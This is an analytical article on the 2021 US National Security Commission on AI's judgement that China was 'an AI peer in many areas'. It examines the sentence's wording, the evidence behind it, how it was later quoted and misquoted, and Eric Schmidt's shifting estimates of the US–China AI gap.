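# The US AI commission's 2021 judgement that China is "an AI peer in many areas"

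## What did the commission say about China, and where?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised the US Congress and the president on AI and national defence. Congress created it in 2018, and it worked from 2019 to 2021. Its Final Report, published in March 2021, is about 750 pages long and opens with a letter from the commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense.

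In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote, "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans ..." In the next sentence, they wrote that they "take seriously China's ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade.

In this kind of writing, a peer is a rival of roughly equal strength. An application is a use of AI in a product or service, such as face recognition or mobile payments, rather than research or computer chips. These are the ordinary senses, since Schmidt and Work don't define either word.

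A section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 established the commission. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the report, the act required it to consider national competitiveness in AI, along with research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and many other subjects, so comparing the United States with other countries was part of its job from the start. The act let the Pentagon pick two of the fifteen members and the Commerce Department one, as the trade publication Inside Defense reported. Congressional leaders picked the other twelve.

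Many members came from the technology industry. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Andrew Moore directed AI at Google's cloud division. Others had worked in government or research, including Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Mignon Clyburn, a former telecommunications regulator.

The commissioners approved the report in a public vote on Monday 1 March 2021. A court had already ordered the commission to open its meetings after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) mentions one abstention, which was unrelated to the assessment of China. Horvitz abstained from the recommendations on relations between government and the private sector, to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest.

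### A letter with two signatures

The contents page of NSCAI's *The Final Report* lists the letter under introductory materials, with the preface, the executive summary and a second letter from the executive director. The commission's main conclusions and recommendations are in the sixteen chapters that follow.

The letter has no footnotes and is openly an appeal for action and money. Schmidt and Work warn that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They call $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment", suggest perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing, and foresee hundreds of billions in federal spending over the following years. The judgement that China is a peer in many areas comes near the end of a paragraph on why the United States should embrace the competition and win it.

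They don't say anywhere in the letter which areas or applications they had in mind. In the next paragraph they condemn China's use of AI for repression and surveillance, and a reader could easily take surveillance to be one of the applications in which China leads. They may well have meant that, but the paragraph is about values, and they don't claim in it that Chinese surveillance technology is better than anyone else's.

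The chapters set out what all fifteen commissioners agreed to put forward as the commission's conclusions. The sentence's placement in a covering letter matters somewhat, because a letter mainly commits the people who sign it and gives them room for a more striking phrase than a chapter might allow. But Schmidt and Work use "we" for the whole commission through much of the letter and write that the members "achieved consensus on critical points". In the preface, the commission goes a little further and reports that the members "reached consensus on the Final Report", which includes the letter. None of this suggests that the other thirteen disagreed with the sentence. It is most accurately attributed to the chair and vice chair, in a letter introducing a report that the full commission approved.

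### Behind overall, level in many fields

Elsewhere in the report, the commission described the United States as still ahead. Its plainest comparison is in Chapter 9, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, where it wrote that the leading indexes of AI progress "generally place the United States ahead of China". (Such indexes typically combine many indicators, such as papers, talent and investment, into one score per country.) It added that the gap "is closing quickly" and that China "stands a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade.

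Chapter 9 also gives some of the detail missing from the letter. The commission credited Chinese companies with "pathfinding advances" in natural language processing (software that works with human language) and facial recognition. Important advances in a field don't amount to parity in it, let alone leadership, but readers can check claims about specific fields.

In the executive summary of its *Final Report*, NSCAI wrote that China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader in the next decade "if current trends do not change". This is the sentence that newspapers quoted most readily alongside the letter. It treats China's overtaking the United States as a future possibility, so it too implies that the United States was still ahead in 2021. Further on, the commission wrote that the United States "retains advantages in critical areas" but that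 the margin of its technological advantage was narrowing.

China could have been a peer in many areas while the United States was ahead overall. Suppose, for illustration, that AI consists of ten fields. The United States is far ahead in three, the two countries are level in five, and China is ahead in two. China is then a peer in many fields and a leader in some. The United States is still ahead overall if its three fields are important enough, as they would be if everything else depended on them, but not if they are minor.

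Work made almost the same calculation in public a few weeks later. At a Pentagon press conference in April, he said, "We do not believe China is ahead right now in AI" (Breaking Defense, 2021). He then went through what the commission called the AI stack, the six layers a working AI system depends on: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration (fitting the parts together). The commission had judged the United States "slightly ahead or ahead" in three layers and China in the other three. Work counted talent, hardware and algorithms as American advantages, which leaves data, applications and integration for China. He said the commission judged the United States to be ahead in AI overall because the three American layers were so central to the rest.

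This is the best explanation of the letter from either signatory, and it settles the question of overall rank, but it doesn't match the letter exactly. Work counted no layer as a tie, so "peer" fits only if a slight lead in either direction still counts as rough equality, which is a reasonable reading but not the only one. He also gave China the whole applications layer, while the letter he and Schmidt signed called it a leader only in "some applications". He may have been simplifying for a press conference, but even he, as a signatory, did not keep to the exact limits of the letter's claim.

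Schmidt's remarks point the same way. On the day of the vote, Defense One quoted him as saying, "My concern is actually that we are ahead but that they are catching up". He told a reporter for Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) that China had a five-year lead in e-commerce systems and electronic payments, and called that "a very big deal". Those are applications in the ordinary sense, so they suggest what he had in mind for the second half of the sentence. Contemporary readers could see that the commission was not announcing overall parity. Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a commentary published on the day of the report's release, treats the problem as how the United States can "keep ahead of a rapidly gaining China".

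### The wording of the January draft

The introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), which the commission circulated two months before the vote, includes a similar judgement in more careful words. The commission wrote that China is already an AI peer "in some areas of research and applications" and is "more technically advanced in some applications". It added that China "could surpass" the United States as the world's AI superpower within the next decade.

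"Some areas" is a smaller claim than "many areas". The draft is also more specific about the kind of area, placing China's parity in research and applications, while "areas" in the letter could include anything, even chips and talent, where Work thought the United States was ahead. The second halves of the two statements are closer in meaning, but they also differ. Being "more technically advanced" means having better technology, whereas a "leader" might have better technology or might only have put ordinary technology to use sooner and on a larger scale. Schmidt's example of electronic payments could fit either description.

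The draft passage also has footnotes, so a reader can at least see what the commission was relying on.

The "some" and "many" sentences come from different texts with different purposes, so they don't show that the commission strengthened its wording between January and March. "Many" appears in the letter from the chair and vice chair, and the January draft has no such letter, since its table of contents starts with the introduction. The draft does show that the commission already had a milder wording when Schmidt and Work published theirs.

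In the same introduction, the commission wrote that only the United States and China had the resources, companies, talent and innovation system to lead the world in AI. It also treated American "private sector and university leadership in AI" as a fact. So in the draft, as in the finished report, the commission saw an American lead overall and Chinese equality in particular fields, and worried about the trend.

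### What goes missing in shorter versions

The peer assessment is short, and each of its qualifiers does some work. People who repeat it often drop one.

The easiest way to shorten the sentence is to stop at "an AI leader in some", dropping "applications". The phrase then seems to mean "some areas", from the first half of the sentence, which is a larger claim. A country can lead in an application such as mobile payments while being behind in the underlying algorithms or chips, whereas a lead in an "area" could be a lead in the science itself. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a paper on how the government buys from AI companies, makes a similar change. It attributes to the NSCAI the observation that China "leads in some areas of AI already", apparently a paraphrase of the letter, though the same paragraph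 allows that the United States may still lead in AI innovation.

A second change is to replace "many areas" with AI as a whole, so that China is simply "an AI peer" or "a peer in AI". This is the most damaging change because it turns a statement about separate fields into one about overall rank, and the commission's view was that the United States was ahead overall. Unlike the original, the altered version contradicts Chapter 9 and what both signatories said in public that spring.

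The ambition that Schmidt and Work took seriously was official Chinese policy. In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. According to a summary by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, China was to become the centre of global AI innovation by 2030 and lead in theory, technology and application. "Within a decade", counted from March 2021, also means by about 2030.

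The commission never predicted that China would overtake the United States in AI. Schmidt and Work described an ambition, Chapter 9 gave China a "reasonable chance" of succeeding, and the sentence in the executive summary depends on current trends continuing. The report's point was that those trends need not continue if Washington acted. The Axios headline says that China will dominate AI unless the United States invests more. That keeps a condition, but "will dominate" is much stronger than a reasonable chance of overtaking, and the article itself is more careful. The 2025 paper on contracting quotes the executive summary's sentence nearly word for word but stops just before the time limit and the condition, leaving a flat statement that China has what it takes to surpass the United States.

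Quoting the passage in full does not prevent misreading either. The Washington Times (2021) printed the peer assessment with the sentences before and after it, but attributed the words to "the final report" rather than to the people who signed them. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* quotes the same three sentences accurately, but presents them as evidence that the commission believed China "appears to be sprinting ahead of the United States". The last of the three sentences, about China's ambition to surpass the United States, makes sense only if China was still behind.

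Someone who quotes only the line about the indexes from Chapter 9, and leaves out the closing gap and the peer assessment, can also distort the commission's view in the other direction, making it sound relaxed about China when it was very worried.

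## What evidence lay behind the judgement, and did it support the word "peer"?

Schmidt and Work cited nothing in their letter, so the best public clue to their evidence is NSCAI's January draft. Footnote 14 of the draft supports a milder sentence, which calls China a peer in some areas. It cites only *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an August 2020 Belfer Center essay by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, the commission's chair. The next sentence says China could surpass the United States within a decade, and its footnote, number 15, cites the Global AI Index, a country ranking that the news company Tortoise Media published in December 2019.

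The commissioners had more to go on than the two footnotes in a draft. They had classified briefings, which they couldn't cite, and several of them ran AI businesses. Perhaps that information made a stronger case, but outsiders can't tell. The footnotes cite the published evidence the commission was willing to rest the claim on, and anyone can check it.

The source cited in footnote 14 was not independent of the commission, though. Allison and Schmidt quote the commission's own interim report five times in their notes. None of those quotations compares the two countries, so the argument about China's rank isn't circular.

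The evidence was also older than its August 2020 date suggests. Allison had already published a nearly identical text in The National Interest, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, in which he described his collaborator only as "a prominent leader in the technology industry". That version refers to 2018 as "last year", so he must have written it in 2019. For the August 2020 version, the two men changed the dates but kept nearly all the numbers.

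### A stronger claim than the commission's

Allison and Schmidt wrote that China "stands today as a full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security applications of AI, meaning an equal across the whole range. They said it was wrong to call China a "near-peer", a somewhat weaker rival.

Further on, they conceded that they expected the United States to keep its lead for a decade in enterprise software (business tools such as automatic billing), advanced semiconductors and quantum computing, and that China was still behind in breakthrough papers. Their "best judgment" was that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pass it.

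A peer can be slightly behind, so the narrow lead doesn't contradict the word. "Full-spectrum" is harder to defend. Even if Allison and Schmidt meant only applications, which would exclude chips and quantum computers, enterprise software is surely an application. The commission did better than its source by citing the essay for parity in "some areas" and leaving out "full-spectrum".

### Payments, a worked example

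Allison and Schmidt grouped their evidence under six headings: products, financial markets, papers and patents, competitions, talent, and national conditions. They gave products the most space, starting with mobile payments. They wrote that Chinese consumers spend $50 by phone for every dollar Americans spend, and that Chinese mobile payments totaled $19 trillion in 2018, while American mobile payments had yet to reach $1 trillion. WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, and Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States.

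Allison and Schmidt's source for the $19 trillion is an article from August 2018, so the figure can't be a final total for that year. The gap was enormous on any count, so its cause matters more than the exact figure. Most American shoppers already had credit cards, which work well almost everywhere, so paying by phone added little convenience. Many Chinese shoppers went straight from cash to paying by phone. Allison and Schmidt come close to making this point when they remark that credit cards seem as old-fashioned to young Chinese people as handwritten cheques do to young Americans. But their comparison omits American card spending, even though card payments also generate data and card companies also use software to detect fraud.

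China's larger population inflates the gap further. *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2021), a comparison for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, counted users instead of spending. In 2019, 577 million people in China and 64 million in the United States used a phone to pay in shops, a ratio of nine to one. As a share of people aged 15 and over, that is about 50% against 24%, or two to one. User counts don't show how much people spent, and Chinese users clearly did far more with their phones. But the fifty-to-one spending ratio is a poor measure of how far apart the two countries were in technology.

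The payments do leave detailed records of what people buy, which companies can use to train AI systems that judge, for example, who is likely to repay a loan. Castro and McLaughlin therefore counted mobile payments as an indicator of data, worth 3 points out of 100, which seems about right. The payments gap is weak evidence that Chinese AI was better, though it is good evidence that China led in using a technology on a vast scale, which is what worried Schmidt when he spoke to Axios.

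### Other products, and the money behind them

Face recognition is a much better example. Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with two going to the company Yitu, two to SenseTime and one to a research institute in Shenzhen. Such a test compares how well the software works, regardless of who buys it, but it can rank only the software that developers submit. Allison and Schmidt then said that the United States had "essentially conceded the race" because of worries about privacy, but the investment figures don't support that. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, by Zachary Arnold, put disclosed investment in security and biometrics companies from 2015 to 2019 at $6.1 billion in the United States and $5.6 billion in China.

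Allison and Schmidt reported that the Chinese company iFlytek regularly beat Google, Microsoft and others in speech-technology contests held in English, and that Chinese teams held three of the top five places in a Stanford reading-comprehension challenge. These results also measure ability, though the source for iFlytek's victories is an entrepreneur's blog. iFlytek's 700 million users, compared with 375 million for Apple's Siri, mostly reflect the size of its home market.

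The drone maker DJI held 70% of the world market. Drones need computer vision, but a company can also win that market by building good, cheap aircraft. Huawei's lead in 5G equipment, also listed under products, is a lead in telecommunications.

On financial markets, Allison and Schmidt wrote that nine of the twenty most valuable internet companies were Chinese, up from two five years earlier. They also wrote that Chinese start-ups received half of the world's venture capital for AI in 2018, and American ones 40%. Their footnote dates the supporting article to February 2017, too early for a 2018 figure. The share appears to be for 2017. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's AI funding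 that year.

If so, the essay described the market at its peak. Brookings found that Chinese investment boomed until 2017 and then dropped sharply, with disclosed totals for 2019 of $25.2 billion in the United States and $5.4 billion in China. Castro and McLaughlin estimated $14.3 billion and $5.6 billion for the same year. These estimates vary widely. For China in 2018, Imbrie and colleagues cited a report of $55.8 billion in total AI financing, about ten times what Castro and McLaughlin estimated for venture capital and private equity. Still, both comparisons for 2019 put the United States far ahead, more than a year before the commission circulated its draft.

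### Papers, patents and supercomputers

The essay's strongest evidence about research is a projection by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the United States. It projected that China would pass the United States in its share of the most-cited half of AI papers in 2019, the top tenth in 2020 and the top hundredth by 2025, though nobody could yet check the 2025 forecast in 2021. These shares reflect how often papers are cited, not only how many are published.

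Castro and McLaughlin found that the average Chinese AI paper was cited less than the average American one. Their measure compares each paper's citations with those of similar papers worldwide, where 1.0 is the average. American papers scored 1.4 and Chinese papers 0.8. A country with a low average can still win a growing share of the best papers if it publishes far more papers overall, and in 2018 China published 24,929 AI papers while the United States published 16,233. Imbrie and colleagues added that Chinese papers draw a disproportionate share of their citations from within China, and that cash rewards for publishing can distort the counts.

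Patent counts are weaker evidence. Allison and Schmidt reported that China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018 and had six times as many patent publications in deep learning, the method behind most recent AI. They warned that "not all patents are equal", but gave this too little weight, since the number of filings depends on what applicants gain by filing. When Castro and McLaughlin counted only highly cited groups of AI patents, they found 28,031 for the United States and 691 for China. That comparison overstates the American lead because it goes back to 1960, and older patents have had longer to collect citations. Their count of international applications, 1,863 for the United States and 1,085 for China, is probably closer to the real balance.

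Allison and Schmidt also mentioned that China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States 116. They left out the second half of the cited article's title, which says that the United States "Holds on to Performance Advantage". According to Castro and McLaughlin, American machines had 27.5% of the list's total computing performance in 2020 and Chinese machines had 23.3%. That near parity is a fair point in China's favour, but it isn't the two-to-one lead you would infer from the number of machines.

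### The wrong Go champion

The main example under competitions is the board game Go. Allison and Schmidt wrote that AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's top champion, Lee Sedol, in 2017. Eight months later, they wrote, Tencent's program Fine Art gave him a two-move head start and also beat him.

They appear to have confused two players. AlphaGo beat Lee, a South Korean, in March 2016, according to one of their own footnotes. Its opponent in 2017 was Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*. Ke also lost to Fine Art in January 2018, as the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P* reported at the time. The National Interest version contains the same mistake.

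Correcting the name barely changes the argument. A Chinese company did build a superhuman Go program within months of DeepMind's victory over Ke. But it was following DeepMind's lead, so this is evidence that China could catch up quickly, not that it could get there first. The error is a reason to check the other figures, several of which also have problems.

The remaining contests have less to do with national AI ability, because a country can train superb contestants without having the best laboratories, and vice versa. Chinese teams took the first three places in a university competition for flying robots. Chinese pupils had won 84 gold medals to the Americans' 52 at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary schools.

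### Graduates and public attitudes

Allison and Schmidt argued that "brain power matters more than computing power" in AI, which helps explain why they emphasised China's graduates. They wrote that China produced 1.3 million graduates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), against 300,000 in the United States, and 185,000 computer scientists against 65,000. China has about four times as many people, so the two countries were roughly level per head in STEM overall, and China was behind in computer science.

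Total numbers matter to a country's strength, so dividing by population doesn't refute the point, but differences in quality might. Imbrie and colleagues cautioned that the education behind these degrees may not be comparable. They also cited a Tsinghua University count of 18,232 AI specialists in China and 28,536 in the United States, with fewer than 1,000 top researchers in China and more than 5,000 in the United States. Allison and Schmidt knew about this gap, and wrote that American companies had recruited more than half of the hundred leading AI experts.

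Their last heading, national conditions, covers government support, looser rules and public attitudes. In a 2017 survey of internet users, 38% of Chinese respondents were willing to share personal data in return for benefits and 8% were unwilling, compared with 25% and 23% of Americans. These conditions might help China do well in future, but they can't show what level it had already reached.

### Other comparisons from the time

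The Tortoise index, the commission's other source, put the United States clearly first. *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race*, Zhang's report in the South China Morning Post, gave the scores as 100 for the United States and 58.3 for China, among 54 countries. Tortoise combined 150 indicators, covering subjects from talent and research to government strategy. Its director, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, told Zicari (2020), in *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh*, that the index measures "capacity", meaning a country's ability to produce and sustain AI now and in the future. She acknowledged that the weights were subjective but said tests had shown they made little difference to the results.

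She also said that, at current growth rates, experts expected China to overtake the United States in five to ten years. Footnote 15 therefore supports the sentence it is attached to, but the source it cites shows China as a distant second. This is consistent with what the commission later wrote about such indexes in Chapter 9.

Castro and McLaughlin published their comparison in the same month as the commission's draft. For most of their 31 indicators, they divided the available points among China, the European Union and the United States in proportion to each one's share, then added up the points. The European Union received the remaining points in each row below.

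| Category | Points available | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Research | 15 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Company development | 25 | 15.5 | 4.1 |
| Hardware | 10 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Adoption | 10 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Data | 25 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Total | 100 | 44.6 | 32.0 |

The think tank chose the weights itself, and giving more weight to adoption would change the totals. If all six categories are weighted equally, the United States still leads, but the gap narrows to about 43 against 34. Adjusting for the size of the workforce widens it to 58.0 against 17.8. China had gained ground on more than half of the updated indicators since 2019, but the overall American lead had grown slightly, mostly because of investment.

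Of the six broad categories in the table, China was well ahead in one, ahead in another and well behind in four, so "peer" is an odd word for the pattern. The two countries were nearly tied only on some individual indicators, such as supercomputing performance and how often people download a country's papers.

Imbrie and colleagues gave no scores and said no single formula could show which country was winning. They judged that China "excels in commercial applications" while the United States was stronger in hardware, top talent and basic research. Chinese AI chips had succeeded mainly at running finished models, and developers still relied on chips from the American company Nvidia to train them. They disagreed with Allison and Schmidt, who had called China the Saudi Arabia of the century's most valuable commodity, data. They wrote that neither country had a general advantage in data, because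 American companies have users worldwide and so collect more varied data.

The researcher Jeffrey Ding had reached a similar view in June 2019. He argued in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI. His testimony was about China's capabilities at the time, but Allison and Schmidt cite it only for the Chinese government's official targets.

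### How well the word fitted in 2021

The case for "peer" is respectable and rests mainly on research and a handful of applications. Imbrie and colleagues reported that Chinese and American researchers had nearly equal numbers of papers accepted at the 2017 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading conference. They also noted that a language model from the Chinese company Baidu had achieved the highest score to date on one assessment. A week after the commission's vote, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) wrote in its *AI Report* (2021) that its new AI Index showed the two countries had become "peer nations when it comes to the study of AI".

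The second half of the letter's sentence, that China was a leader in some applications, was accurate. China led in face recognition by measured accuracy, and in mobile payments and small drones by scale of use. Axios also said, in its article on Schmidt's interview, that China led in some aspects of payments and face recognition.

"An AI peer in many areas" rated China higher than the published evidence supported. China was a peer in research output, face recognition, speech and language processing, and perhaps supercomputing, but not in chip design, leading researchers, private investment or the basic software tools that AI developers use, and much of the rest depended on those four. Whether the areas where China was a peer count as "many" depends on how finely one divides the field. The January draft's wording, "some areas", was safer.

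People also disagree about how far behind a country can be and still count as a peer. Axios summed up the commission's position as "just a few years' lead" for the United States, a reporter's phrase rather than a measurement. A defence planner preparing for the next twenty years might reasonably regard a country a few years behind as a peer, but an engineer comparing the best American and Chinese chips in 2021 would not have.

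## How has the judgement been used since 2021?

Journalists were the first to repeat the peer assessment, though some preferred a more dramatic line. Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) opens with China's "might, talent, and ambition", then quotes a warning that, without action, the United States "will likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" in the next decade. That warning is stronger than the "reasonable chance" in Chapter 9, though still conditional. The headline of The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* comes from Schmidt and Work's remark in the letter about American unreadiness, rather than from the peer assessment.

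The Washington Times (2021) printed the whole sentence on 2 March, the day after the vote, and used it as a warning. Its article begins with the commission urging the government to spend billions "or risk getting left behind in China's dust". This wording fits the purpose of the letter better than it fits the sentence, because it implies that China would be ahead, while the sentence calls China a peer.

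Michael Klare, a scholar of war and peace, quoted the same words in The Nation to attack the report. He compared the commission's argument with Cold War claims of a weapons "gap", with AI-enabled devices in place of bombers and missiles. The best known of those claims, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, was false, because the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union. The comparison suggests that the commission was exaggerating, but Klare doesn't test whether China really was a peer. He objects to what the commission wanted to do about it.

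Chinascope's *Expert Group Issued Artificial Intelligence Report*, an undated summary from around the time of the release, also repeats the sentence word for word. It correctly credits the letter rather than the report, but names only Schmidt.

All three kept "many areas" and "some applications", unlike the 2025 paper on government contracts.

### Official documents

There is little sign that the sentence became an official reference point. Web searches for the wording found no report from the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office, the Defense Department or the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that repeats it. Such searches can miss a quotation deep inside a long document, but they would probably have found some examples if officials quoted it routinely.

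Officials and their advisers have made many similar statements. CRS, which writes briefings for Congress, described China as "widely viewed as the United States' closest competitor" in the international AI market, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *US Congressional Research Service Says China the Strongest Competitor*. This is a weaker claim than "peer", because the closest competitor can still be far behind. CRS may also have written it before the letter came out.

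Sullivan, an army officer, was more optimistic about the United States in *The U.S., China, and Artificial Intelligence Competition Factors*, an October 2021 study for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. He judged the country "well-positioned to maintain competitive advantage" over China in AI, provided it made progress on alliances, technical education, domestic manufacturing and foreign talent. Otherwise, he wrote, China could "quickly narrow the AI gap". He was mainly interested in who would set international norms for AI and didn't directly test the commission's claim, but he plainly thought the United States was still ahead.

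According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, published in November 2024, China's technological progress threatens American economic and military leadership if China can overcome its problems. Those include American restrictions, a weak economy and the inefficiency of state-directed innovation. This makes the outcome depend mostly on whether Beijing can fix its own difficulties, whereas the NSCAI had made it depend mostly on whether Washington acted.

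Michael Kuiken, a member of the Review Commission, went further at an event in May 2025. "I think they're doing better than we think they are," he said, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He added that Americans should always assume China's best work is "behind the curtain". That assumption can't count as evidence of China's level, because no published result could contradict it, though it may be a sensible precaution for a defence planner.

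Congress has also heard the opposite view. Jeffrey Ding, the researcher whose 2019 testimony Allison and Schmidt had cited, told the Senate intelligence committee in 2023 that American analysts were overestimating China's ability to deploy AI, as Delaney reported in the South China Morning Post. He asked how well China had adopted earlier information technologies at scale. This bears on the second half of the letter's sentence, because leading in a few popular applications is different from spreading AI through a whole economy. In April 2026 Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, described China to a House committee as a fast follower whose ambitions exceed its abilities. He still wanted Congress to act firmly against what he called an illicit campaign to acquire American AI.

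Analysts have continued to use the word "peer". One analyst at CSIS, a Washington think tank, called China the United States' "principal peer competitor in the field of technology", which covers much more than AI. Williams (2025) wrote in The Washington Quarterly that "China is a peer competitor in AI", with no mention of areas or applications. Neither statement should count as a citation of the letter, because "peer competitor" was common in American defence writing long before 2021, and Williams was making his own judgement four years later, when the evidence had changed.

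It would also be a mistake to credit the sentence with particular laws. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 paid for new chip factories in the United States, and Schmidt and Work had asked for such money. But Congress had already authorised a chip subsidy programme in January 2021, two months before the letter. Chip shortages, lobbying by manufacturers and worry about dependence on Taiwan helped to get the programme funded.

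### What the commissioners did next

The commissioners did not rely on the word "peer" when they promoted the report. Seapower's *Clock Ticking for Strategy to Maintain U.S. Global Lead in Artificial Intelligence* records Work saying at the Pentagon press conference on 9 April that American technological predominance was "under severe threat" from China. The corresponding sentence in the report has only "under threat". Later that month, according to Hudson (2021), in *NSCAI Commissioners on the Importance of AI*, members described a slim American lead that was shrinking rapidly. A lead about to disappear is arguably a better argument for spending money than parity.

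In October 2021, as the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private think tank, to continue its work. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, ran it. In September 2022 SCSP published its first report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*.

The Michael Dukakis Institute's *America's AI edge fading fast to China* attributes that report to the "congressionally-mandated" NSCAI, which had closed almost a year earlier. *AI Leadership at Stake in the U.S. vs. China Tech Race*, a blog post by the AI company SparkCognition, names the correct publisher. The two groups overlap in people and subject, so the error is easy to make, but it presents a private group's opinions as those of an official body.

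SCSP named AI, microelectronics and 5G telecommunications as the most important fields up to 2030. It described a future in which China wins, earns trillions of dollars from new technology and exports its methods of surveillance. This scenario describes what losing might mean, so it can't be used to confirm or correct the 2021 estimate of where China stood. Neither can a later SCSP report on Chinese data centres, written with the company Strider Technologies. AFCEA's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* describes that report as being about a state campaign to dominate AI, which is mainly a claim about ambition.

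Allison, who co-wrote the 2020 essay with Schmidt, returned to the comparison with three colleagues in *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021). Harvard's Belfer Center published the paper in December 2021, with a note that the views were the authors' own and not the university's. Schmidt was not an author and the commission no longer existed, so the paper isn't a second verdict from the commission.

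In the same month, Allison and Schmidt wrote a Wall Street Journal article headlined "China Will Soon Lead the U.S. in Tech". In 2022 The Hill published a reply to such claims, "No, China is not winning the AI race". By then people were arguing about whether China was winning, a claim Schmidt and Work had not made in the letter.

### Schmidt's changing estimates

Schmidt has compared the two countries in public many times, and his estimates have not moved steadily in one direction.

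| Date | Schmidt's estimate |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | China will catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030 |
| August 2020, with Allison | The United States will keep a narrow lead for five years, then China will pass it |
| March 2021 | The United States is ahead, but China is catching up |
| May 2024 | The United States is two or three years ahead |
| November 2024, at Harvard | Chinese models have come surprisingly close, despite American limits on chip exports |
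| December 2024, on ABC News | China has caught up within the past six months |

Schmidt's 2017 forecast about 2020 was wrong by his own account, since he still put the United States ahead in March 2021. His later changes of view are harder to judge because the subject changed. In 2017 he was talking about AI in general and the industries built on it. By 2024 the discussion was mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, a field that the American company OpenAI had transformed with ChatGPT in late 2022. China could therefore have been level in face recognition in 2021, years behind in chatbots in 2023 and close again in 2024.

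Even so, his estimate of the lead fell from two or three years to zero in about seven months. Either Chinese companies caught up that fast, in which case the earlier figure was a poor guide to how long the lead would last, or at least one of the two estimates was well off. In both cases, a reader shouldn't rely much on any single number from him.

In August 2025 Schmidt and Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that American companies were too preoccupied with building superhuman AI, while China was putting existing AI to use. This point is close to the second half of the letter's sentence, and it is the part of Schmidt's view that has changed least.

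### Does talk of a race create one?

Klare mainly objected that the commission's plans would "fuel a new arms race". The reasoning is familiar from nuclear weapons. American leaders hear that China is level or nearly so, and they spend more and restrict trade. Chinese leaders see this as hostile and speed up their own programmes, which seems to confirm the Americans' fears. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, had warned in 2018 that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder.

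The commission can't have started the competition, because China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI came before the commission existed. The commission may have intensified the competition, but that is hard to show because American export controls and Chinese industrial policy both had many other causes.

Klare also feared that US research universities would become outposts of the Defense Department, and that closer vetting of Chinese students and scholars would lead to discrimination against them. These objections would apply even if the peer assessment were accurate.

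*The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2021 essay in The American Prospect, argues that the supposed race with China makes large American technology companies look essential to national security and makes regulating them look reckless. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who later became president of the messaging service Signal, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman wrote it as a review of a book on AI by Schmidt, Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher. The commission is an obvious case to test this argument on, because many of its members came from the technology industry. Axios reported that it also asked for research spending to double each year until it reached $32 billion.

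A financial interest is a good reason to check the figures behind a claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. Several figures in the 2020 essay were too favourable to China.

Asia Times' *America's AI edge fading fast to China* (2022) was harsher about SCSP's first report, suggesting that talk of democracy against authoritarianism might be "ideological cover" for attempts "to stop the rise of a peer competitor". The article criticises American policy but accepts the word "peer" without argument. People on both sides of this dispute can therefore agree about China's level while disagreeing about what should follow from it.

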